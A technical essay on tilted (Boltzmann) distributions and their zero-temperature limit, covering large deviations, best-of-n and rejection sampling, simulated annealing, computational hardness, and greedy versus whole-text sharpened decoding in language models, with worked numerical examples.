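Bryc's converse goes from averages back to probabilities. Suppose the limit Γ(f) exists for every bounded continuous f, and the distributions are exponentially tight, meaning that for any exponential rate, the probability outside some compact set shrinks at least that fast. *Sum rules and large deviations for spectral matrix measures* (2016) states that the distributions then satisfy a large-deviation principle whose rate I(x) is the highest value of f(x) − Γ(f) over all such f. On a compact set, exponential tightness is automatic. *Maxitive monetary risk measures* (2022) notes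 that if a candidate rate function already satisfies Varadhan's formula, compact level sets are enough for the converse, meaning that the options with rate at most c form a compact set for every c.

### A cold decision and a long sequence

Lowering the temperature of one decision and lengthening a sequence at a fixed temperature both produce exponentially small probabilities, but the distributions concentrate on different outcomes. Burenev and colleagues give a physical example of each. In a gas of N particles at a fixed temperature, the energy per particle settles on a typical value, and the speed, which is the growing factor in the exponent, is N. Their other example, the only one that resembles the zero-temperature limit, is a single particle in a landscape of hills and valleys. Its jumps between valleys become rare as the random noise fades, and the speed is the inverse of the noise strength.

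Take 1,000 fair coin flips, with a reward equal to the number of heads. The options are the 2^1000 possible sequences, and the best one is all heads. Each head multiplies a sequence's weight by e^β, so the tilted distribution is the same as flipping 1,000 independent biased coins, each with

P(heads) = e^β / (1 + e^β).

At β = 2, the probability of heads is 88.1%. A typical sequence of 1000 flips has about 881 heads, give or take 10. The most likely single sequence is all heads, with probability 0.881^1000, or about exp(−127). A particular sequence with 881 heads is less likely by a factor of e^238, because it has 119 fewer heads, but about 10^157 sequences have exactly 881 heads.

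Varadhan's lemma, now with speed L, explains the 127. Under fair flips, the share of heads s has rate function I(s), and tilting adds 2s per flip to the exponent. The exponent per flip is then 2s − I(s), which is 1.307 for all heads and peaks at 1.434 when s is 88.1%. The difference is 0.127 per flip, or 127 over the whole sequence, and the total grows in proportion to L.

Raising β closes the gap. The probability of all heads is about exp(−L e^(−β)), which reaches one half when β is about log L + 0.37.

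| Flips | Share of heads at β = 2 | Probability of all heads at β = 2 | β that makes all heads 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.1% | 28% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 88.1% | exp(−127) | 7.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 88.1% | exp(−126,928) | 14.2 |

The answer therefore depends on the order of the limits. The probability of all heads tends to 1 if β goes to infinity with L fixed, and to 0 if L goes to infinity with β fixed. If both go to infinity with β = log L + c, the probability tends to exp(−e^(−c)), which can be any value between 0 and 1, depending on the constant c.

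The earlier finite bound is almost useless here. The base probability of all heads is 2^(−1000) and the gap is 1, so the bound requires a β of about 693 to make all heads 50% likely. It treats every other sequence as having 999 heads, though most have around 500. Hayase and Karakida's threshold does much better because it counts how many options come close to the best. Including all heads itself, 1,001 sequences are within one head of the top, so the threshold is log 1,001, or about 6.9.

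A similar rule holds for other independent choices with additive rewards. If the best symbol at each position has base probability m, the second-best has s, and their rewards differ by Δ, the best sequence becomes 50% likely at a β of roughly [log L + log(s/m) + 0.37]/Δ. Someone who only wants a high average reward per position can ignore the log L term, because that average depends on β but not on length.

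### Why selecting for high average reward produces a tilt

Tilted distributions also appear when nobody has set a temperature. Suppose we draw a long sequence of L options independently from π0 and keep it only if its average reward is at least c, where c is well above the average reward under π0. By the Gibbs conditioning principle, the individual options in the sequences we keep follow a tilted distribution.

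The explanation starts from Sanov's theorem, which concerns the histogram of a sequence, meaning the share of positions that each option fills. The probability that L draws from π0 produce a histogram close to q is

exp(−L KL(q‖π0)),

again to exponential order. Burenev and colleagues point out that Boltzmann had done this calculation for gas particles about 80 years before Sanov. Among all histograms with an average reward of at least c, the one with the smallest divergence from π0 is exponentially more likely than any that differs noticeably from it. Finding it is the same problem as getting a given expected reward at the lowest divergence, and the solution is πβ, with β chosen to make the expected reward equal to c.

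In the three-option example, the average reward is 5.40 under π0 and 8.47 under πβ at β = 1. If a long sequence of L draws from π0 averages at least 8.47, then about 2.3% of its entries are A, 83.8% are B and 13.9% are C, the same proportions as under πβ at β = 1. The divergence of πβ from π0 is 1.60 nats, so such a sequence has a probability of about exp(−1.60 L).

The result applies to individual draws as well as to the histogram. *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) gives the simplest version, in which the distribution of the first draw, given a high average, tends to the tilted distribution. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) proves convergence in KL divergence when the histogram is required to lie in a more general set. This set must satisfy a form of convexity, and excluding its boundary must not change the smallest divergence.

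The distribution of selected sequences still differs slightly from a tilted distribution. Suppose we select sequences of 1,000 fair flips that have exactly 881 heads. The closest tilted distribution has β of about 2, but its number of heads has a standard deviation of about 10, while every selected sequence has 881 heads. The KL divergence of the selected distribution from the tilted one is about 3.2 nats in total. This total grows like half the logarithm of the number of flips, so the divergence per flip goes to zero.

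The principle can fail when the draws have different distributions. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) describes normal variables whose variances have a finite sum. If the variances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, fixing the sum of all the variables halves the variance of the first one. Tilting a normal variable moves its mean but leaves its variance alone, so no tilt can reproduce the smaller variance.

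Conditioning can also lead to more than one limit when the reward depends on pairs. *Gibbs Conditioning, Atypical Consensus and Splitting Gibbs Measures on Random Regular Graphs* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers people with independent yes-or-no opinions on a random network where everyone has the same number of neighbors, and conditions on unusually high agreement between neighbors. If each person has three neighbors and opinions are evenly split, there is a single limit as long as no more than 75% of neighboring pairs agree. Above that, the limit has either a yes majority or a no majority, even though the setup is symmetric between the two. The network problem can have several solutions because it is not convex, unlike the histogram problem for independent draws, which has only one.

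### Best-of-n with exponentially many samples

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the best of n draws from the base, is another form of selection. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for long sequences it approaches the tilted distribution. Let n = exp(Lδ), and let πβ be the tilted distribution over sequences whose divergence from the base is Lδ, or δ nats per token. Then

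(1/L) KL(best-of-n‖πβ) → 0 as L goes to infinity.

The proof assumes that the base model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and that a sequence's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. It also requires some technical conditions, for example that no two tokens have equal probabilities. The budget δ must be small enough that some tilted distribution has divergence δ. The limit is log(1/p), where p is the base probability of the best token. This limit is somewhat stricter than the range in the theorem.

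Sanov's theorem explains the result. Among exp(Lδ) draws, the expected number with a histogram close to q is about exp(L[δ − KL(q‖π0)]), where π0 is now the distribution of a single token. Histograms with a divergence below δ therefore appear in enormous numbers, while those above δ almost never appear. The best draw has the highest-reward histogram within a divergence of δ, which is the tilted one.

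It remains to show that similar rewards imply similar distributions. Best-of-n diverges from the base by at most log n, which equals the budget Lδ. Yang and colleagues show that if a distribution is within this budget and its expected reward is within ε of the optimum, its divergence from πβ is at most βε. The reward shortfall ε becomes negligible compared with L, so the divergence from πβ does too.

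In the coin example at β = 2, the tilted distribution diverges from the original by 0.328 nats per flip, so the matching number of draws is exp(328), far more than anyone could make. The best of them would have between 878 and 880 heads about 97% of the time, whereas the tilted distribution has a mean of 881 and a standard deviation of about 10. The total divergence between the best draw's distribution and the tilted one is about 2.2 nats, or 0.002 per flip. The total grows slowly with sequence length, because the number of heads spreads out under the tilted distribution but hardly does in the best draw. Yang and colleagues describe the divergence itself as vanishing in their summary, but their theorem establishes this only for the divergence per token.

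They also conjecture that unlikely rewards have the same rate function under both methods. The coin example contradicts this, because the two methods produce similar typical outputs but give rare ones very different probabilities. Best-of-n returns all heads only if at least one draw is all heads, which has a probability of about exp(328 − 693), or exp(−365). Under the tilted distribution, the probability of all heads is exp(−127). A fair coin breaks the condition that no two tokens have equal probabilities, but a coin with a 50.1% chance of heads satisfies all the assumptions and gives nearly the same exponents.

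Independent tokens are a poor model of language, and best-of-n sampling can make even independent tokens dependent. Yang and colleagues show this with two-token sequences and n = 2. The best token appears in each position 33% of the time. If the positions were independent, it would appear in both 11.2% of the time, but it does so 7.8% of the time.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the theorem to Markov outputs, where the probability of the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The chain must be aperiodic and able to reach any state from any other, and the reward must be a sum over adjacent pairs of states. With n = exp(Lδ), the divergence per token again goes to zero. The proof replaces Sanov's theorem with its Markov version, which is about the frequencies of transitions instead of single tokens.

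The tilted distribution is then also a Markov process, though its transition probabilities can change with position. Far from the end of the sequence they settle to

p(a → b) = P(a → b) exp(β r(a, b)) h(b) / (λ h(a)),

where P is the base model's transition probability. The factor h(b) measures how much state b helps to earn reward later, and λ makes the probabilities add to one. A step with a low immediate reward can therefore become more likely if it leads somewhere better.

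This removes the main assumption that is less realistic for language, but it still assumes that the reward is additive. That assumption suits a penalty for repeated words, for example, but fits a reward for a correct proof poorly, since one wrong step can invalidate an otherwise good proof.

For a single decision, Balasundaram and Rameshwar work out when best-of-n and tilting agree exactly. If no two options tie, best-of-n multiplies an option's base density by n F^(n−1), where F is the probability that a base draw has a lower reward. Tilting multiplies it by exp(βr)/Zβ. These factors are equal for every option only if log F increases linearly with reward, with slope β/(n − 1), up to some maximum. A finite list of options can come close to this pattern but cannot match it exactly. With n = 10 and 100 equally likely options whose rewards approximate the pattern, the divergence is about 0.000016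 nats. It is still an open question how close the two methods come for arbitrary rewards and sequences of ordinary length.

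## Can a real sampler reach the limit, and at what cost?

A real sampler can reach the zero-temperature limit, but it may take impractically long. If the maximizers have total probability m under the base distribution, a method that only draws from that distribution needs about 1/m draws to find one. A method that moves step by step between neighboring options can be much faster, but it can get stuck on a local peak for a time that grows exponentially with β. For some problems, most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

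### Rejection sampling

The simplest exact method draws an option x from π0 and accepts it with probability exp(β[r(x) − r*]). If it rejects x, it draws again. The chance of drawing and accepting x on one try is π0(x) exp(β[r(x) − r*]), which is proportional to πβ(x), so the accepted option follows the tilted distribution exactly. Ortega and colleagues use this procedure to model a decision maker who inspects options at random and takes the first one that is good enough, with β setting how strict the test is.

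Summing over all options, each try succeeds with probability Zβ/exp(β r*). The expected number of draws is the inverse of this, and it also equals the tilted probability of the maximizers divided by their base probability:

expected draws = exp(β r*)/Zβ = πβ(maximizers)/m ≤ 1/m.

In the three-option example, A, B and C have rewards 10, 9 and 5 and base probabilities 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9. The cost rises as follows.

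| β | Probability of A | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 23 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 69 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 996 |
| Limit | 100% | 1,000 |

These are averages. In the limit, a 99% chance of finishing takes 4,603 draws.

The logarithm of the expected number of draws is KL(πβ‖π0) + β(r* − M), where M is the expected reward. The expected number of draws is therefore at least the exponential of the divergence. Near a smooth peak, the divergence grows without limit as β increases, so the number of draws does too. In the earlier example of a peak inside a cube with sides of length 10, the sampler needs about 40 draws in one dimension at β = 100 and about 400 at β = 10,000. In 100 dimensions, it needs about 10^160 at β = 100.

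### A million options

Ortega and colleagues tested rejection sampling on a million options with a uniform base. They randomly assigned the options rewards equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, then ran the sampler 300 times at each β. As β increased, the average reward rose by smaller and smaller amounts, while the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to β.

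The second result follows from the acceptance rate, which is the average of exp(−β[1 − x²]) over x between 0 and 1, or about 1/(2β) when β is large. At β = 100, the sampler evaluates about 199 of the million options, and its average reward is about 0.99. With a billion options and the same spread of rewards, it would still evaluate about 199.

The expected number of draws depends on the base probability of good options, not on the total number of options. If m(t) is the base probability of all options whose reward is within t of the maximum, each draw succeeds with probability at least m(t) exp(−βt). Setting t = 1/β shows that the expected number of draws is at most e/m(1/β).

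Finding the single best option takes many more draws. The top two rewards differ by only about two millionths, so β has to be in the millions, and the expected number of draws approaches one million. With a billion options it would approach a billion. The sampler then has no advantage over checking every option once.

Checking every option also has the benefit of not needing r* in advance. Rejection sampling needs a target at least as high as the best reward, and both kinds of error are costly:

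- If the target is too high by an amount c, the output is still correct but the expected number of draws grows by a factor of exp(βc). A target of 11 in the three-option example costs 22,000 times as many draws at β = 10.
- If the target is too low, the sampler accepts every option above it with certainty and can no longer tell them apart. With a target of 9, it always accepts both A and B, so as β goes to infinity it returns A 1% of the time and B 99% of the time.

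The highest reward is easy to determine when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, but much harder when a trained model assigns the scores.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that sampling from a language model can take about exp(β Rmax) draws in the worst case, where Rmax is the highest possible reward. The ceiling of 1/m still applies, so this figure matters when good answers are extremely rare. The paper recommends a penalty based on the χ² divergence instead. The solution multiplies each base probability by β(r − λ) where this is positive and by zero elsewhere, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add to one. For rewards between 0 and Rmax, that factor is at most 1 + β Rmax, so rejection sampling takes at most that many draws on average.

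The χ² version's saving in draws disappears at the limit. In the three-option example, it needs only about 20 draws at β = 10 but returns A just 2% of the time. Once β reaches 1,000, it returns A every time but needs 1,000 draws on average, the same as before.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n fixes the number of draws in advance and does not need r*. It includes at least one maximizer with probability

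1 − (1 − m)^n.

With m = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this chance is 63%, and in the example the sampler returns B in almost all the other cases. Raising it to 99% again takes 4,603 draws.

Best-of-n also has a limited divergence from the base. If no two draws ever tie, averaging the logarithm of the factor n F^(n−1) from the previous section gives a divergence of exactly log n − (n−1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound in general, although many papers on language models had used it as if it always held. With two equally likely options, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as n increases.

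The difference is visible in the three-option example.

| n | Chance of returning A | True KL (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.44 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 4.56 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 6.91 | 8.21 |

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate as long as n² times the largest base probability is small enough that the same option rarely comes up twice. Once n is well above 1/m, the formula overestimates how far the sampler has moved from the base by at least about log(nm) − 1, which is 1.30 nats in the last row.

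*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other divergences. The forward KL, KL(π0‖best-of-n), can be as large as n − 1 − log n, which is 992 nats at n = 1,000, because best-of-n makes poor options almost impossible.

A softer version draws n options and then picks one with probability proportional to exp(βr). It approximates πβ without knowing r*. According to *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026), the divergence of the tilted distribution from this method's output is at most

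log(1 + Var(exp(βr)) / (n E[exp(βr)]²)),

with the variance and the mean taken under the base. As β goes to infinity, this bound tends to log(1 + (1 − m)/(nm)). For m = 0.001 it is 0.69 nats at n = 1,000 and 0.01 at n = 100,000. Cooling further does not reduce the error, because the method cannot pick an option it never drew.

### Why local search gets stuck

All of these methods start afresh with every draw. Local search instead changes the current option a little at a time, which can take far fewer steps. In the earlier example of 1,000 fair coins with one unit of reward per head, rejection sampling at zero temperature takes 2^1000 draws on average to get all heads. A local search can instead pick one coin at random, redraw it from its tilted distribution, and repeat. Once it has picked every coin at least once, it has an exact sample from πβ, which takes about 7,500 steps on average at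 any β.

The coins are easy because turning over a tail always raises the reward. Other problems have local peaks, options better than all their neighbors but not the best overall. The Metropolis algorithm, published in 1953, is the standard way to sample from πβ in such cases. With a uniform base, it proposes a random neighbor of the current option and moves there if the reward is no lower. If the reward is lower by u, it moves with probability exp(−βu). It needs neither Zβ nor r*, and if it runs long enough at a fixed β, its distribution converges to πβ.

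Suppose there are three options in a row, B, V and A, with rewards 9, 7 and 10 and equal base probabilities. To get from B to A, the chain must pass through V, whose reward is two lower than B's. At each step it proposes moving left or right with equal probability, and stays put if there is no option in that direction. From B it moves to V with probability ½ exp(−2β), and from V it moves to B or A with equal probability. The expected number of steps from B to A is 4 exp(2β) + 2.

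| β | Probability of A under πβ | Expected steps from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% | 32 |
| 2 | 87.9% | 220 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 88,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1.9 billion |

Rejection sampling would need at most three draws on average here. The chain takes billions of steps at β = 10 because it has to cross the valley, and at zero temperature it never leaves B.

In general, the chain's waiting time depends on the depth of the worst trap, h. This is the smallest number such that every option has a path to a maximizer along which the reward never falls more than h below its starting value. In the example, h is 2. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) explain in *Simulated Annealing* that each attempt to escape the worst trap succeeds with probability of order exp(−βh). When there is a single best option, the time the chain needs to settle into πβ grows like exp(βh).

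### Cooling slowly

Simulated annealing is designed to avoid the traps by starting hot and lowering the temperature as the chain runs. The chain crosses valleys easily while hot, then settles on good options as it cools. The name comes from metallurgy, where slow cooling lets larger crystals form.

Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and Bayesian Restoration*, proved that a sampler can reach the limit if the temperature falls slowly enough. They wanted to restore noisy images, so each option was a whole image, and each step redrew one pixel given its neighbors. Let N be the number of pixels and R the difference between the highest and lowest reward. If the temperature falls to zero but stays at or above NR/log t at step t, the image converges to a maximizer, with every maximizer equally likely.

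They also pointed out that nobody could follow this schedule. With 20,000 pixels and R = 1, reaching a temperature of 0.5 would take e^40,000 steps. In their experiments, they replaced NR with a constant of 3 or 4 and counted full sweeps of the image instead of single steps. These runs gave good results after 300 to 1,000 sweeps, although the theorem does not cover them.

Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, found the exact condition. If the temperature T(t) falls to zero, annealing converges to the set of maximizers if and only if

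Σ exp(−h/T(t)) = ∞,

where the sum runs over all steps. For the schedule T(t) = c/log(1 + t), this means that c must be at least h. Each term is roughly the chance of escaping the worst trap at that step. If the sum is infinite, the chain gets infinitely many escapes. If it is finite, the chain may be stuck forever.

In the example with B, V and A, the threshold is c = 2. Suppose the chain is at B after 100 steps. With c = 1, its probability of leaving B at step t is ½(1 + t)^(−2). These probabilities add up to 0.005 over the remaining steps, so the chain has at most a 0.5% chance of ever leaving. With c = 2, the probability is ½(1 + t)^(−1), which has an infinite sum, and the chain eventually reaches A and stays there. But it still has about a 10% chance of not having reached A after a million steps.

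Slow cooling still takes exponentially many steps. At c = h, the schedule takes about exp(βh) steps to reach inverse temperature β, roughly as many as the chain would need to settle at that β. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis note that the constants in the convergence guarantees are often larger than the number of options, so we cannot conclude from the guarantees that annealing beats exhaustive search. For very long runs, a random walk that moves without regard to reward and keeps a record of the best option visited has a better guarantee.

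Annealing often does better in practice than these guarantees suggest. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe a problem with N independent three-option choices, where sampling at a well-chosen fixed temperature finds the best of the 3^N combinations in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with N. In tests they review with fast, geometric cooling, annealing beat the best traditional methods by up to about 5% at dividing some networks into two parts, but did consistently worse than a specialized method on the traveling salesman problem. Cohn and Fielding (1999), in *Simulated annealing*, report that practitioners usually prefer schedules that do not converge, because the convergent ones are too slow. They give examples where a fixed temperature, or even fast cooling, is justified in theory as well as in practice.

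### Langevin methods

Langevin methods are the continuous counterpart. Each step follows the gradient of the reward and adds Gaussian noise, with less noise at lower temperatures. At a fixed temperature and with very small steps, the long-run density is proportional to exp(βr).

The threshold for cooling is the same kind as Hajek's. Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization*, consider the schedule T(t) = c/log t, which succeeds if c is above the critical depth h and fails if c is below it. When it succeeds, they bound the probability of still being more than δ below the top by a constant times t^(−a), with

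a = min(δ/c, ½[1 − h/c]),

up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For h = 2 and δ = 0.5, the best choice is c = 3, which gives a = 1/6. Making the bound ten times smaller then takes a million times as long. Their upper limit on the constant grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Global Convergence of Third-Order Langevin Dynamics for Non-Convex Optimization via Simulated Annealing*, study a process with momentum. It has a velocity and a further variable, which smooth out the noise before it reaches the position. The process still needs logarithmic cooling, and its continuous-time rate has the same exponent a. The proven gain is that a computer can take larger steps. With the numbers above, making the bound ten times smaller takes about 300 million times as many steps, compared with 10^12 times as many for the basic method. These figures compare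 the bounds proven so far, and the basic method may be faster than its bound. In experiments on small neural networks, both momentum methods performed better than the basic one.

The alternative is to keep the temperature low and fixed. De Bortoli and Desolneux bound the distance between the zero-temperature limit and the output of such a method when it estimates its gradients from data. The first part of their bound measures how far πβ is from its limit, and it shrinks as the temperature falls. The second part measures how far the algorithm is from πβ, and it grows as the temperature falls because the process mixes more slowly. Offsetting that growth requires smaller steps and more accurate gradients.

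De Bortoli and Desolneux also distinguish two barriers. The kinetic barrier is the depth h, which controls how long the sampler takes to move between peaks. The thermodynamic barrier is the difference in reward between the best peak and the next best, which controls how much probability πβ gives to the wrong peak. In the example with B, V and A, the kinetic barrier is 2 and the thermodynamic barrier is 1. Deepening the valley would make A harder to reach without making it less likely under πβ.

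### Why no fast method can work for every problem

A fast sampler for low temperatures would solve hard optimization problems. One example is finding the largest independent set in a network, which is the largest group of nodes with no two directly connected. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

To turn this into a sampling problem, let the base include each node with probability one half, and let the reward be the number of chosen nodes minus the number of connections between them. Removing one end of a connection never lowers the reward, so any best choice can be turned into a largest independent set by removing nodes until no connections remain. Rewards are whole numbers, so the gap Δ is at least 1, and m is at least 2^(−N) for N nodes. By the bound on the odds of missing, a β of N log 2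 + log 99 gives a maximizer 99% of the time. For 100 nodes, this β is only about 74. A polynomial-time sampler at that β would let us find a largest independent set in polynomial time, which is impossible unless NP = RP, meaning that fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

Sampling can become hard well before the limit. *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization* (2019) cites a theorem about choosing an independent set with probability proportional to λ raised to its size, so λ corresponds to e^β. The paper's own formula, exp(λ × size), does not match the theorem. In networks where every node has k neighbors, fast approximate sampling is possible when λ is below (k − 1)^(k−1)/(k − 2)^k, and impossible above it unless NP = RP. For k = 3, the threshold is λ = 4, or β ≈ 1.39. For k of 6 or more, the threshold is below 1, so even choosing uniformly among all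 independent sets (β = 0) is hard.

Finding one maximizer can be easy even when sampling from the limit is hard. *Separations between #BIS and #IS* (2026) shows this by attaching a separate new node to each node of a network whose independent sets are hard to sample uniformly. The new nodes together form a largest independent set, so finding one is easy. But each independent set of the old network extends to exactly one largest independent set of the new network, formed by adding the new partners of all the nodes it leaves out. Sampling the zero-temperature limit with a uniform base is therefore as hard as sampling uniformly from the old network's independent sets.

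These results concern the worst cases. *A Faster Approximation Algorithm for the Gibbs Partition Function* (2016) gives the example of the ferromagnetic Ising model, a model of a magnet in which each site points up or down and the energy is lower when neighboring sites agree. Computing its partition function exactly is intractable in general, yet a polynomial-time approximate sampler exists. A chain that flips one site at a time can still get stuck with nearly all sites up or nearly all down, so one algorithm can fail on a problem that another handles efficiently.

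### What a limited sampler returns instead

With a fixed number of samples, lowering the temperature stops helping at some point. In the original three-option example, the limit always returns A, while best-of-1,000 returns A 63% of the time and B 37%. A tilted distribution with β of about 5.1 gives the same proportions. For long sequences, as the previous section showed, best-of-n and tilting can be close when n matches β, but they no longer match if β goes to infinity while n stays fixed.

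A sampler can have a nearly optimal score and still be far from its target. A distribution q falls short of the best penalized score by KL(q‖πβ)/β, which is why *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats optimizing that score as equivalent to approximate sampling. But at low temperatures β is large, so even a large divergence can produce a small shortfall. At β = 100, best-of-1,000 falls short by only 0.34, although its divergence from πβ is 34 nats. As β grows, the shortfall approaches 0.37 and the divergence goes to infinity.

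The output of local search also depends on where it starts and which options count as neighbors, neither of which appears in the formula for πβ. If a zero-temperature climber starts at random among B, V and A, it is equally likely to end at A or B. Gradient training also depends on its path, as the collapse of trained policies showed. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives an example in which training first makes the best response exponentially rare, although finding it by sampling from the base model would take six draws on average.

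## Is a language model at temperature zero doing the same thing?

A language model at temperature zero does the same thing, but only one token at a time, because the temperature setting changes the probabilities of each next token separately. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, which is known as greedy decoding. The finished text is not necessarily the most probable text or the one with the highest reward, and in practice it may differ between runs.

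### Cooling tokens and cooling whole texts

A language model gives every possible next token a score, divides the scores by the temperature T, and applies softmax. This is equivalent to raising each next-token probability at T = 1 to the power α = 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. Each step is therefore Boltzmann sampling with a uniform base, the model's score as the reward, and β = α.

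Suppose the first token is a with probability 0.6 or b with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations can follow a, so each complete text that starts with a has probability 0.06. Only one continuation can follow b, so the complete text that starts with b has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks a and produces a text with probability 0.06, although the text that starts with b is almost seven times as likely.

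The alternative is to raise the probability of each complete text to the power α, then rescale the results so they sum to 1. This is called the power distribution. The table compares the probability that a text starts with *a* under the two methods.

| α | Cooling each token | Cooling whole texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 18% |
| 4 | 84% | 0.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

At α = 2, cooling each token favors the token with probability 0.6, since its weight is 0.6² = 0.36 and the other token's is 0.4² = 0.16. Cooling whole texts favors the other token, because the ten texts that follow the first have a weight of only 0.06² each, or 0.036 in total, while the single text that follows the other still has 0.16. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two methods are equivalent.

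Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact difference. Cooling whole texts multiplies the per-token odds of a over b by

exp((1 − α) [H(a) − H(b)]),

where H is the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the continuations of each token. For n equally likely continuations it is log n, so the factor in the example is 1/10 at α = 2 and 1/1000 at α = 4. Computing it requires information about everything that could follow each token, so no adjustment to the next-token probabilities alone can reproduce the power distribution in general.

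### Where reward comes in

The power distribution is a tilted distribution whose reward is the text's own log-probability. If r(x) = log π0(x), then π0(x) exp(β r(x)) equals π0(x)^(1 + β), so α is 1 + β. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* combines both kinds of cooling, using a separate reward r, in a distribution proportional to π0(x)^α exp(β r(x)). Raising α with β fixed moves this distribution toward the most likely text under π0, while raising β with α fixed moves it toward the text with the highest reward.

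The difference remains after training on a reward. If a trained model matches πβ exactly, its most likely text maximizes r(x) + (1/β) log π0(x), which still favors texts that were common under the base. In the three-option example, B is the most likely option at β = 1, so a model trained at that β and then set to temperature zero always returns B, even though A has the highest reward.

### The likeliest text can be a poor one

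Greedy decoding often misses the likeliest text, and for years this was an advantage. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly for a model's likeliest translation of a sentence. Adding a word can't raise a text's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation already less likely than the best complete one. They tested it on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German model. Greedy decoding missed the likeliest translation for 73.6% of the sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the likeliest translation contained no words. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, while greedy decoding scored 29.3.

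The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) reports one explanation, which is that the likeliest text has so little probability that small errors in the model determine which text it is. But Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad likeliest text. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good abstract has probability (1 − ε)/2^100 and each bad output has probability ε/10, so the bad outputs become the likeliest texts once ε exceeds about 8 × 10^−30. A sampler at temperature 1 would almost never produce them, but an exact search for the likeliest text would always return one.

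Other kinds of noise have the opposite effect. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling error, a typical sample contains about ten errors, but the most likely story contains none.

The problem persisted in larger models, though training them to follow instructions reduced it. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the models' most likely responses to 1,000 prompts. For LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, 70.7% were empty. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When LLaMA's most likely response was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

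Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models that write out long chains of reasoning on problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. Several ordinary instruction-following models rarely looped.

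Imperfect learning can cause loops even when the training data would not. In one artificial task, the training examples move forward from a junction 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. Five paths lead forward, and a small model cannot learn which one is right, so it gives each about 14%. Going back is then the most likely step, and a greedy model takes it again and again. Raising the temperature breaks the loop but doesn't teach the model the right path, so its responses remain longer than necessary. Model providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

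### Sampling from the sharpened whole-text distribution

Karan and Du used a version of the Metropolis algorithm to approximate the power distribution without any training. The sampler picks a random position in the current text, discards everything from there on and has the model write a new ending. It accepts the new text with probability

min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old)/q(new)),

where p is the model's probability for a whole text and q is the probability of writing its ending during this step. The second ratio corrects for endings that the model proposes often. To avoid starting from a bad full-length text, the sampler builds the text in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten rewrites after adding each block.

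The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on tests of mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA). The last row shows the same model after reinforcement learning with GRPO on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature per token | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole-text sharpening | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
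| GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Whole-text sharpening comes close to reinforcement learning on two tests and beats it on the third. But lowering the per-token temperature alone provides about three quarters of the improvement on MATH500 and HumanEval. The extra few points take much more computation, since the sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

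Accuracy was highest at α = 4 and changed little above α = 2, so moving closer to the limit didn't help. As α goes to infinity, the sampler accepts only rewrites that make the text more likely, like the zero-temperature climbers that get stuck on local peaks.

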